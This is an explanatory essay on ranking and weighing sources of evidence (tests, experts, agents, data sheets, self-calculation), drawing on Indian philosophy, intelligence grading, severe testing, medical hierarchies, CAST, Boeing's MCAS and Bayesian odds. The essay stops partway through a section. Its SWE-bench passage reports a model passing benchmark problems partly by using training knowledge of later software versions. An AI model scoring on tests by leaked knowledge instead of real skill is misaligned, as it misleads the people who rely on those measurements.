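# How to rank and weigh sources of evidence by their reliability

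## Five kinds of source and what it means for one to contradict a belief

Evaluating a source means deciding how much its reports should change one's beliefs. Historians do this with chronicles and intelligence officers with informants, and both professions have written rules for it. The decision is hardest when a report contradicts an existing belief, because one must then work out which is wrong. AI systems face the same problem. Here, a system has a belief when it stores a claim and acts on it.

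Suppose a planning system in a workshop believes that a steel bracket will hold 500 kilograms. Before anyone hangs a motor from it, the system collects five reports that disagree.

| Source | Report | How the source is connected to the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Load test | A sample bracket broke at 430 kg | The bracket's strength caused the result |
| Engineer | Hang no more than 250 kg | A trained person examined the bracket and judged it |
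| Another agent | It holds 600 kg | The agent passed on a figure from elsewhere |
| Data sheet | It holds 600 kg | The manufacturer wrote the figure down earlier, for every bracket of this model |
| The system's own calculation | It holds 580 kg | The system inferred the figure from its other beliefs about the steel and the dimensions |

Here, a source is anything that produces a report on a question, including an instrument or the system's own arithmetic. The five kinds differ in how they get from the fact to the report, and each can go wrong in its own way.

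In a direct test, the fact being tested causes the result. A weaker bracket, for example, would have broken sooner. The test misleads when something else affects the result, such as a badly calibrated scale, or when the sample differs from the bracket on the wall. An expert can notice problems nobody thought to measure, such as a poor weld, but may also judge from habit or on matters outside her field. Another agent may pass on a figure without a condition that applies to it, because it dropped the condition or never received it. A data sheet can be out of date if the factory has changed the steel since it was printed. The system can always do its own calculation with little effort, but the result carries over every error in the beliefs it used.

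The kinds overlap. Testimony is any report that reaches us through a statement, whether spoken, written or generated, so it includes what we learn from the engineer, the other agent and the data sheet. It often includes the load test too, because a planning system learns that the bracket gave way by reading a log that somebody or something wrote. All five sources except the calculation lie outside the system and can serve as external validators, or outside checks on what the system believes.

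### Reliability, strength and authority

People who argue about which source to trust are often arguing about different things. Reliability is how often a source is right on a stated class of questions. The class matters because an engineer with an excellent record on steel may do no better than a passer-by on glue. It also helps to measure separately how often a source is right about true claims and about false ones, since it can be good at recognising sound brackets but poor at catching weak ones.

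How strongly a report bears on a claim depends on how much more probable the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Two reports from the same source can therefore differ in strength. Suppose an engineer is so cautious that she refuses nearly every bracket she is shown. Her refusal gives the system little evidence that a bracket is bad, because she refuses good ones too, but her approval would be strong evidence that it is good. A report from an excellent source can also have no bearing on the claim, as when an accurate thermometer on the workshop wall shows the room's temperature.

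Authority concerns who may decide. If the workshop's rules give the engineer the final say on what hangs from the wall, the system should plan for 250 kg, but it doesn't have to believe that the bracket would break at 251 kg. If it has good evidence that the engineer is wrong, it has reason to tell her. Whether it may hang the motor anyway depends on the rules, not on the load test results.

The prior is the probability the system gives its claim before taking a report into account, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. The posterior from one report becomes the prior for the next, so a broken sample that would overturn a guess may only slightly lower the probability of a belief that rests on two hundred earlier tests.

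Finally, two sources are conditionally independent when, once the truth is fixed, an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. Three of the five reports support the system's belief and two count against it. But suppose the other agent took its 600 kg figure from the data sheet, and the system took the strength of the steel from the same sheet. If the factory has switched to a weaker alloy since the sheet was printed, all three figures are wrong together. Because they share this source of error, the three supporting reports are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

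### What to do with a contradiction

When a source contradicts a belief, the obvious response is to revise the belief, which is right when the report is strong and the prior is modest. The system can also keep the belief and doubt the source. This is reasonable when the source has a poor record or when the report would require many other well-supported beliefs to be false. It is the response most open to abuse, since anyone can protect any belief by finding fault with each source that contradicts it. A fair check is whether the system would have found the same fault if the report had supported the belief.

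A third possibility is that nobody is wrong. The manufacturer's 600 kg may apply to a load spread evenly along the arm, while the technician hung the test weights from its outer end, where they strain the joint far more. The engineer's 250 kg may include a safety margin, which would make it a limit for use rather than a prediction of the load at which the metal fails. If so, the three reports are compatible, and the problem is the system's belief, which leaves out where the load sits. Checking for such a misunderstanding takes a question or two, so it makes sense to do it before throwing out either the belief or the source.

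When none of this settles the matter, the system can suspend judgement or test again. Suspending judgement is hard if a motor already hangs from the bracket, because leaving it there is also a decision. A second test is most useful when it removes a particular doubt about the first, for example by using a different scale and a bracket from the same batch as the one on the wall. If the first scale was faulty, using it again would mostly reproduce the same error.

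### Old rankings, and how they differ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011) describes almost twenty centuries of debate in Sanskrit over the *pramāṇa*, or knowledge sources, mainly perception, inference and testimony. The Cārvāka materialists accepted only perception. They argued that inference rests on generalisations that go beyond anything a person has perceived, and that testimony rests on the unproven assumption that the speaker tells the truth. Their opponents replied that nobody could act without relying on inference, and that the sceptic relies on it whenever he uses a word and expects it to keep its meaning.

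Yogācāra Buddhists and the Vaiśeṣika school treated testimony as a kind of inference, in which a hearer reasons that the speaker is trustworthy and has made a certain statement, so the statement is true. The Nyāya school counted testimony as a separate source, alongside perception, inference and analogy, and held that a hearer normally learns directly from being told, without this reasoning. For Nyāya, the speaker must be an *āpta*, someone who knows the truth and wants to communicate it without deception. One early commentator added that even foreigners could qualify. The Mīmāṃsā school agreed that speakers err but exempted the Veda because, it held, nobody had composed it.

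The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in the Indian schools a *pramāṇa* by definition never yields a false belief, so the schools were not ranking sources by error rate. They held that a mistaken perception only resembles a perception. A person with two conflicting reports still has to find out which one is genuine. Many of these philosophers recognized this problem, and when two rival theses each had apparent support from a source, they used *tarka*, reasoning from suppositions, to establish a presumption in favor of one of them.

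European historians ranked sources differently. Ernst Bernheim (1889) and Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos (1898) told historians not to let the majority of sources decide. When two sources disagreed, historians were to prefer the one with more authority, meaning the one produced by an expert or an eyewitness, and to use common sense if nothing else helped. This rule doesn't help much with the bracket, because it ranks experts and eyewitnesses equally, and the engineer is the expert while the load test is the nearest thing to an eyewitness. Two Scandinavian textbooks of the late 1990s, by Torsten Thurén and Sebastian Olden-Jørgensen, would favor the load test, because they rank relics, the physical traces of an event, above narratives, and a snapped bracket is a relic. The American historian Louis Gottschalk was wary of ranking whole sources at all. He wanted historians to establish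 the credibility of each particular in a document separately, whatever the general credibility of its author.

### The intelligence services' two-part grade

Intelligence services built a version of Gottschalk's distinction into a code for rating reports. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information, and must choose each independently of the other. The British Admiralty's naval intelligence staff devised the code around the time of the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes it as the scale that doctrine prescribes for information from human sources. In Valentina Dragos's transcription of NATO's 2003 standard, A marks a tried and trusted source, E one that has proved unworthy of any confidence, and F one that nobody has used before. The numbers run from 1, "confirmed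 by other sources", to 5, "improbable", with 6 for information whose truth the officer cannot judge.

An officer may award a 1 only if it is certain that the report comes from a different source than the information already on file. If there is doubt, the best available grade is 2. This rule guards against counting one source as three, as in the bracket example. However, information that flatly contradicts earlier reports gets a 5, so the load test, from a laboratory with a good record, would enter the file as B5. If the file holds only an outdated data sheet and its copies, the test gets that low grade for contradicting an error.

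The evidence on how officers use the grade in practice is old. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) reports a field exercise in which Baker, McKendry and Mace examined the grades that officers assigned. The letter and number matched in rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on) in 87% of cases, and B2 alone made up 74% of all grades. The officers mostly used only a few of the 36 possible grades.

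Samet then studied people who read the grades, 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course. They completed the same set of paper tasks twice, two weeks apart. Ten of them treated the letter and the number as independent, as the manual required. The other 27 assumed that a report with a C for its source would most likely have a 3 for its content. Their assumption was understandable. The manual measured a source's reliability by how often its reports turn out to be true, so learning that a source is good ought to raise one's estimate that its latest report is true.

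When one report had a better letter for its source and another had a better number for its information, the captains chose the one with the better number in 72% of cases in the first session and 78% in the second. They gave events reported under A3 a mean probability of 0.74 and events reported under C1 a mean of 0.87. A drop of two levels on the source scale counted against a report about as much as a drop of one level on the information scale.

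The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on what they meant. Asked how likely a report was to be true if its source was "completely reliable", they gave answers from 0.65 to 0.99; for "not usually reliable", they gave answers from 0.15 to 0.70. So one captain trusted a D source more than another trusted an A source. The true spread may be wider, because Samet had excluded twelve officers whose answers were incoherent. The captains were in training, many were new to the scales, and they judged the grades with hardly any context, so the figures may not carry over to experienced analysts at work. Still, the result shows a limit of any scale made of words. Readers can use it to decide which of two reports to prefer, but not by how much, and they need to know how much when one good source contradicts three middling ones. Samet suggested replacing the pair of grades with a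 single number for the likelihood that the report is true, based on all the available information, including the source's actual record.

### Four views

That suggestion is one of several answers to what should decide a conflict like the one over the bracket. Those who put direct tests first hold that a result caused by the fact itself outranks anyone's statement about it, an idea built into medicine's hierarchies of evidence. Those who weigh reports by error rates reject fixed ranks and give each report the weight its source's record warrants, so a careful engineer's statement can outweigh a careless test. Defenders of deference argue that people without training in a field should adopt the judgement of those who have it, because the untrained are badly placed to assess the evidence directly. Those who stress coherence, meaning how well beliefs fit together and support one another, judge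 a report by how well it fits with the rest of what is known, and they require far more support for a report that would overturn a great deal than for one that would overturn little.

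## The view that direct tests come first

The first argument for direct tests is that nobody's opinion affects the result. Whether a bracket breaks in a test doesn't depend on the technician's hopes or the manufacturer's reputation. An engineer's judgement of the same bracket can also reflect unrelated things, such as an impatient customer or the last ten brackets she saw.

People who hold this view also argue that testimony mostly passes on the results of earlier tests. A data sheet is worth reading because somebody once loaded brackets and wrote down what happened, and an engineer's feel for steel comes largely from tests that she or her teachers ran. Each time someone passes a result on, a digit or a condition can go missing. If each person in a chain repeats a figure correctly 95% of the time and nobody corrects anyone else's mistakes, the figure is right about 77% of the time after five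 people. A new test replaces that chain with a single step, in which the planning system reads a log of the result.

A doubter can also repeat a test. Someone who suspects the laboratory of cheating can buy a bracket and break it herself, but she can't check the data sheet by rereading it. This helps when people disagree about whom to trust, because they can still agree on a procedure.

### What makes a test severe

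Some tests provide almost no evidence. Suppose the technician hangs 100 kg from the bracket and it holds. The result is consistent with the belief that the bracket will hold 500 kg, but a bracket that could hold only 150 kg would also have passed.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around this problem, most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). The idea goes back to Karl Popper, who held that science advances by exposing hypotheses to tests that could refute them. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) sets out Mayo's weaker principle, that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws. Under her stronger principle, data are good evidence for a claim if it has passed a severe test, meaning that the data fit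 the claim and the test would very likely have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

Mayo also quantifies severity. Suppose the laboratory breaks four brackets from one batch, they fail at 440 kg on average, and such averages typically miss the batch's true mean by about 20 kg, following the usual bell curve. To find how severely the data test the claim that the true mean is below 500 kg, we calculate how often four brackets would average more than 440 kg if the true mean were exactly 500 kg. This would happen 99.9% of the time, because 440 is three typical errors below 500. The same calculation gives very different results for other claims.

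| Claim about the batch's mean strength | Severity with which it passes |
|---|---|
| Below 500 kg | 0.999 |
| Below 460 kg | 0.84 |
| Below 440 kg | 0.50 |
| Below 430 kg | 0.31 |

The four brackets are therefore excellent evidence that the batch is too weak for a 500 kg load and poor evidence that its mean strength is below 430 kg. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) describes this as the severe tester's extra step of asking which values the data support after a hypothesis passes or fails. The figures describe how well the test could have exposed an error, not how probable the claims are. Unlike a posterior probability, they don't depend on what anyone believed beforehand.

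The calculation works because the bracket claim has a clear boundary at 500 kg, but many claims have no clear boundary. If "this drug saves lives" is false, the drug may have no effect or may kill few or many people, so it isn't obvious what result to expect. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) calls it a serious difficulty that Mayo gives no general way to calculate the probability of the data when a claim is false.

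A test's severity also depends on everything the testers did, including what they left out of their report. Suppose the laboratory broke twelve brackets and reported only the four weakest. The reported figures would be accurate, but the 0.999 would be meaningless, because a sound batch could easily have produced four weak brackets out of twelve. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that Mayo therefore asks readers to audit the whole procedure, including the unreported parts, for this kind of selection. So even someone who puts tests first has to find out how the testers behaved.

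### A fixed order of sources

Logicians who study belief revision, or how beliefs should change when new information arrives, have a precise version of the view. *Belief revision by examples* (2014) distinguishes revision, in which new information counts as more reliable than old, from merging, in which both count equally. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* extends the idea to any number of sources in a strict order, where a lower source matters only if every higher one leaves the question open.

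The rule compares possible situations two at a time. Situation *x* counts as more plausible than situation *y* if some source ranks *x* above *y* and every higher source rates the two as equally plausible. Suppose the planning system ranks the load test first, the engineer second and the data sheet third, and has to determine whether the bracket will hold 500 kg and whether it will rust outdoors. The load test determines the bracket's strength, so the system rejects the data sheet's figure of 600 kg. The test doesn't measure rust and the engineer has no opinion about it, so the system accepts the manufacturer's statement in the data sheet that the coating is rustproof.

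Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed the standard theory of belief revision in 1985. In 2000, Pedrito Maynard-Reid and Yoav Shoham showed that it is a special case of combining ranked sources, in which there are two sources, an informant and the person informed, and the informant ranks higher.

A fixed order can be applied without knowing error rates, and repeating a claim doesn't change the result. If a thousand websites reprint the 600 kg figure, the load test still takes precedence. However, independent evidence doesn't change the result either. The load test would take precedence even if the laboratory's scale were wrong one time in five and ten engineers with excellent records had each examined the bracket separately and approved it.

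The logic also doesn't explain why tests should be at the top. *Belief revision by examples* points out that when someone combines sources for the first time, information about their relative reliability has to come from outside the process. Treating all sources as equal doesn't avoid the problem, because people who don't know how reliable their sources are aren't justified in assuming they are equally reliable, as Liberatore (2021) argues in *Merging with unknown reliability*. In his example, two sources score how unlikely three scenarios are, and doubling one source's weight changes how plausible the scenarios are. Anyone who wants to put tests first therefore needs evidence that tests are more reliable, and medicine has looked for that evidence longer than most fields.

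### How medicine ranks evidence

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that took shape in the early 1990s, gave doctors lists that rank types of study. Most lists put randomised trials, or systematic reviews that combine several of them, at the top. They then place cohort studies, which follow people who received a treatment in ordinary life, and case-control studies, which start with people who already have a disease and look back at what they were exposed to. Reports on single patients rank lower still. Expert opinion and reasoning from how the body works usually share the lowest rank.

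A randomised trial is the closest medicine comes to a direct test. Researchers let chance decide who gets the drug, so sicker patients are as likely to be in one group as in the other. In a large trial, the groups then differ in little except the drug. If many more people die in one group, the cause is either the drug or chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce such a difference. In a cohort study, doctors or patients choose the treatment, and whatever influenced that choice may also affect who dies.

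GRADE, a rating system that an international working group began to develop in 2000, uses the ranking only as a starting point. For each outcome, such as death or pain, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In the standard version, evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, where nobody assigned the treatment by chance, starts at low. Reviewers then lower or raise the rating.

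| Change | Reason | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they had, or many dropped out |
| Down | Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why |
| Down | Indirectness | The studies used different patients, doses or outcomes from those in question |
| Down | Imprecision | Too few patients took part to pin down the effect |
| Down | Publication bias | Researchers probably left disappointing results unpublished |
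| Up | Large effect | The treatment at least halves or doubles a risk |
| Up | Dose and response | Larger doses go with larger effects |
| Up | Opposing errors | The likely errors would have hidden the effect, yet it appeared |

Trials with two serious faults can therefore be rated low, the same as ordinary observational evidence, while observational evidence of a very large effect can be rated high. Under the logicians' fixed order, trials would always rank above observational evidence.

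### The heart-rhythm trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, is a common example of why expert opinion sits so low on these lists. After a heart attack, some people have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) began their report on the trial, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, by noting that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Doctors reasoned that since the beats went with a higher risk of death and the drugs suppressed them, the drugs should save lives.

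Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a listing of the trial's design, patients first took the drugs openly so that the researchers could see who responded. Only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. This was the most favourable test of the doctors' reasoning, because everyone in the main trial had already responded to the drugs as the theory required.

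In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count, after an average of ten months, of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the researchers stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

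Experts knew that the drugs suppress extra beats, but they were wrong to think this would keep patients alive. They too had relied on tests, since heart monitors record extra beats directly, and nothing suggests that the monitors were faulty. CAST is therefore evidence for testing the outcome one cares about, in this case survival, instead of something that usually goes with it. It is weaker evidence that a test of any kind is more reliable than an expert.

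### Counting reversals

One trial can't show how often this happens. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for medical reversals, meaning established practices that a randomised trial found to be no better than an older or lesser treatment. They searched *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 articles reporting randomised trials of a medical practice. Of these, 1,373 tested a new practice, and 1,229 tested an established one and either supported it or were inconclusive. The other 415 were apparent reversals. The team dropped 19 of them because systematic reviews contradicted them, which left 396.

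The remaining 396 are 13% of all the trials, but about 24% of those that tested an established practice. One tested the tight, thigh-length stockings that national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots formed in 10% of patients who wore them and 10.5% of those who didn't. Of the patients who wore them, 5% had side effects such as skin damage, compared with 1% of the others.

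Researchers tend to run trials of practices that somebody already doubts, and leading journals favour surprising results, so these figures don't show that a quarter of medicine is useless. They also can't show that trials are more accurate than experts, because a reversal here means only that the trial went against the practice. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and nobody had reviewed the other 78. These reviews aren't a fully independent check, because they consist largely of randomised trials, sometimes including the trial in question. The count does show that a practice can stay in national guidelines for years without working, which is reason enough to test the practices they recommend.

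### How much the type of study predicts

If randomised trials are much more accurate than observational studies, the two should often disagree. Researchers have checked this by taking treatments studied in both ways and dividing one estimate of the effect by the other, so a ratio of 1 means the estimates agree perfectly. *Randomized controlled trials*, an article about evidence in vascular surgery, describes a 2014 comparison by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research. That comparison drew on 14 reviews covering 1,583 meta-analyses and 228 medical conditions, and found little evidence of significant differences between the two designs. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* likewise found no significant average difference for drugs, but substantial variation from study to study.

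That variation matters when judging a single study. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* matched 54 pairs of studies, each pair addressing the same nutritional question, and found an average ratio of 1.00 between their estimates. But the predicted range for a new pair was 0.64 to 1.56, wide enough for one study to report a benefit and the other a harm. In nine pairs, the estimates differed by more than chance would readily explain, compared with about three expected if the two designs had been measuring exactly the same effect.

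Critics of the hierarchies can argue that if cohort studies give no more favourable results than trials on average, knowing only that a result came from a trial is less informative than its rank suggests. Defenders can point to the spread across the 54 pairs, since errors that cancel in the average can still affect a patient whose doctor has read only one study. Neither argument is decisive, because nobody knows how much of the spread comes from bias. A trial of a vitamin may enrol older people or use a higher dose than the cohort study did, in which case both results can be correct.

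The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues in *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014) that medicine should stop using evidence hierarchies altogether, including the most sophisticated ones. The hierarchies rank methods mainly by how well they guard against one or a few kinds of bias, but the quality of evidence depends on much else, such as how many people took part, whether the researchers chose a sensible outcome to measure, and whether the patients resembled the ones the doctor will treat. A small, careless trial still ranks above a large, careful cohort study, so a reader who relies on the rank will trust the worse evidence.

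GRADE's adjustments answer part of this complaint, and Cochrane's guidance has moved closer to Stegenga's view. Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024), in *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, advise reviewers to look at specific features of a study, such as which parts the researchers planned in advance, instead of labels like "cohort" or "case-control". But once reviewers judge every study by its features, its rank matters less. The rank is still a useful default for readers who know little about a study beyond its type, but that is far weaker than the logicians' rule that the higher source always wins.

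### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Software seems ideal for putting tests first, because running a program takes little effort and anyone can repeat it. SWE-bench Verified used tests to measure how well AI models write code on a set of 500 problems. Each problem came from a real fault that programmers had reported and fixed in public software. A model received the report and the faulty code, then wrote a fix that had to pass a set of hidden tests.

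OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function the original programmer had written, `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. A model that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

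OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. Some passes were misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning included information from its training about the later version of the software. That information helped produce a result that was supposed to measure programming skill.

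OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 of its 731 public problems broken, while human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict. Others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass, which was the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the problems. By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the problems. If roughly 30% are broken, they must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

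In both audits, people read the tests and overruled them, which counts against any rule that a test result always beats an expert's judgement. But experts had also missed many problems of this kind in 2024, when three engineers independently reviewed each candidate for SWE-bench Verified to screen them out. The auditors found these problems only after a capable model kept failing the same tests, which gave them a reason to look again.

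### When a system obeys one sensor

A test that measures the right thing can still fail if its instrument breaks. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes such a failure. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots disabled it. False readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

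MCAS worked much like the logicians' fixed order. One sensor's reading came first, and neither the other sensor nor the pilots' efforts to pull the nose up could override it. In the earlier version Boeing built for a military tanker, MCAS received data from at least two sensors, and the pilots could switch it off just by pulling back on the stick. On the 737 MAX, pilots had to recognise the problem and carry out a separate procedure.

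Boeing's experts disagreed about MCAS, so the case does not show that the company should have listened to experts instead of instruments. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Other engineers asked about faulty readings again in June 2016, and a review meeting decided that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later told the committee that its technical experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage the problem with familiar techniques. The company assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten and described the result as catastrophic. The case offers evidence both for and against putting direct tests first, because MCAS acted on a bad reading from one instrument, and Boeing relied on expert judgement when a direct test had already given it reason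 for doubt.

The committee also blamed poor management and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, so the sensor was only one of several causes, though it was the easiest to fix. Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* reported that the regulator required MCAS to receive data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service.

### Checks on the test itself

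Defenders of direct tests can accept that all these failures happen and reply that testers know how to catch them. The simplest method is to try the test on a case where they already know the answer. A technician who hangs a 100 kg reference weight on the scale and reads 86 kg learns that the scale is wrong before testing any brackets. The same method catches a test command that reports success without running any tests. Laboratories repeat the check and recalibrate because instruments change with age.

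SWE-bench had a check of this kind. Its new tests had to fail on the faulty code and pass with the original programmer's fix. But the tests that required `get_annotation` met this condition because the original fix contained that function. The check used one right answer and one wrong one, so it could show only that the tests distinguished between those two. It would also need several correct fixes that work in different ways, to find tests that are too strict, and plausible but incomplete fixes, to find tests that are too lenient.

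Controls address a different problem: a result might have happened anyway. Everyone in CAST had recently had a heart attack, so doctors expected some of them to die. Without a placebo group, 63 deaths among the 755 treated patients might have seemed normal for the disease. Doctors could tell that the death rate was far too high only by comparing it with the 26 deaths among 743 similar patients on placebo.

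Extra sensors help when one of them might fail. With two, software can detect a disagreement and stop acting, but it can't determine which sensor is wrong. With three, it can usually rely on the two that agree. This works only if the sensors fail independently, since ice that blocks all three may cause the same false reading in each.

These checks don't stop people from reading too much into a sound result, so testers also need to state the gap between what they measured and what they claim. CAST enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors then applied its result to many other heart conditions, including stable coronary disease, without direct evidence that the drug was harmful there. If that is right, doctors drew too wide a conclusion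 from a trial that had itself exposed an earlier unsupported conclusion. The workshop's load test has the same kind of gap, because the technician hung weights from the end of one sample's arm, while the planning system's question is about a motor near the middle of a different bracket.

With these checks in place, a direct test is usually the best single source on the exact question it tests. But physicists have sometimes been right to keep a theory and reject the measurement that contradicted it. The checks also depend on some of the testimony that direct tests were meant to replace. The technician trusts the 100 kg reference weight because it came with a certificate. He could weigh it on another scale, but somebody had to calibrate that scale too. Eventually he has to rely on whoever made the reference, and how much he should trust them depends on how often such people are wrong.

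## The view that each report should be weighed by its source's error rates

Weighing a report by its source's record requires knowing how often the source makes that report when it is true and how often when it is false. Whether the source is a test, a person or a document matters only as a clue to those two rates.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns those two rates into a change of belief. It is simplest in odds. The odds that a bracket will fail are the probability that it will fail divided by the probability that it will hold, so a probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

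posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Counting cases shows why multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio works. Suppose the planning system is assessing whether a bracket will break under 500 kg, and 100 of every 1,000 brackets like it do. A load test gives the result "fails" for 95% of the brackets that would break and 2% of those that would hold. Out of 1,000 brackets, that is 95 that would break and 18 that would hold, so after a "fails" result the odds that the bracket will break are 95 to 18, or about 5.3 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio, 0.95 divided by 0.02, gives the same answer.

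The system then adds two reports on the other side. Suppose the data sheet lists 90% of the brackets that would hold as strong enough, but also 60% of those that would fail. The system also checks whether "this bracket will hold" is consistent with its other beliefs. This check passes for 95% of the brackets that would hold and 85% of those that would fail.

| Report | Probability if the bracket will fail | Probability if it will hold | Likelihood ratio | Odds of failure afterwards |
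|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.11 |
| Load test: fails | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 5.28 |
| Data sheet: holds | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 3.52 |
| Consistency check: passes | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 3.15 |

Odds of 3.15 to 1 are a probability of about 0.76, so the system should expect the bracket to fail even though two of the three reports favour it. The consistency check hardly matters because bad brackets pass it nearly as often as good ones.

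A high likelihood ratio doesn't by itself make a claim probable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives the example of a test that comes out positive in 99% of the cases where a hypothesis is true and 2% of those where it is false. If the hypothesis is true in only 0.5% of cases, a positive result multiplies the odds by about 50, but the odds are still only 1 to 4. The hypothesis is still probably false because it was so improbable before the test.

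Logarithms make the sources easier to compare. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, they turn the multiplication into addition, so each report adds or subtracts a fixed amount. In base 2, each unit is one doubling of the odds. The system starts at −3.17, the test adds 5.57, the data sheet subtracts 0.58 and the consistency check subtracts 0.16. The total is 1.66 doublings above even odds, which is again 3.15 to 1.

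### How the order changes with the rates

Suppose an engineer had examined the bracket instead of the load test being run. She predicts failure for 80% of the brackets that would fail and for 15% of those that would hold, a ratio of 5.3. If she predicts failure and the other two reports stay the same, the probability of failure is about 0.26. She is right more than four times out of five, but her report isn't strong enough to outweigh the prior and the two reports that point the other way.

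This doesn't show that tests outrank experts. Suppose the laboratory has a poor scale and takes its samples from the wrong batch, so its test fails 70% of the weak brackets and 30% of the sound ones.

| Source of the report "fails" | Likelihood ratio | Final probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Good load test | 47.5 | 0.76 |
| Engineer | 5.3 | 0.26 |
| Poor load test | 2.3 | 0.13 |

The poor test now ranks below the engineer, although the bracket's strength still affects its result directly, without relying on anyone's opinion. The ranking also matters when the engineer predicts failure but a test passes the bracket. Together, the two reports favour the bracket holding if the test is the good one, and failure if it is the poor one. Both tests are the same kind of source, so the different conclusions come only from their error rates.

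Even when the error rates are known, sometimes no single ranking of sources is right. Suppose a scanner finds cracks in 30% of the brackets that would fail and in only 0.5% of those that would hold. Finding a crack multiplies the odds of failure by 60, more than the good load test can raise them. But finding no crack divides the odds by only about 1.4, whereas passing the load test divides them by about 20. The scanner therefore ranks above the load test when it finds a crack and far below it when it doesn't.

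### Reports that share an error

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the sources are conditionally independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that the outcomes of separate experiments usually are independent given a hypothesis. But agents and documents often aren't independent, because they copy from each other.

Suppose another agent reads the log of the load test and tells the system that the bracket fails. If the system treats this as a second test, it multiplies the odds by 47.5 again, and the probability of failure jumps from 0.76 to 0.99. But the agent would have repeated the log whether or not the log was right, so its report adds nothing. The exact rule is to multiply the odds by the probability of the second report *given the first* if the bracket will fail, divided by the same probability if it will hold. For a pure copy, the two probabilities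 are equal, so the ratio is 1.

The error is smaller when the dependent report is weak. If the consistency check only repeats what the data sheet says about the steel, the system should ignore it, but doing so changes the final probability only from 0.76 to 0.78. It therefore makes sense to look for shared errors among the strongest reports first, and to check whether agents who agree have any basis for agreeing besides a common origin.

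### When the source's reliability is itself uncertain

So far, the system has known every source's error rates. More often it has only a rough idea of how good a source is, and a surprising report raises doubts about the source as well as the bracket. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002) built a simple model of this in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*. In their model, a source is either always right or no better than a random device, and the system doesn't know which.

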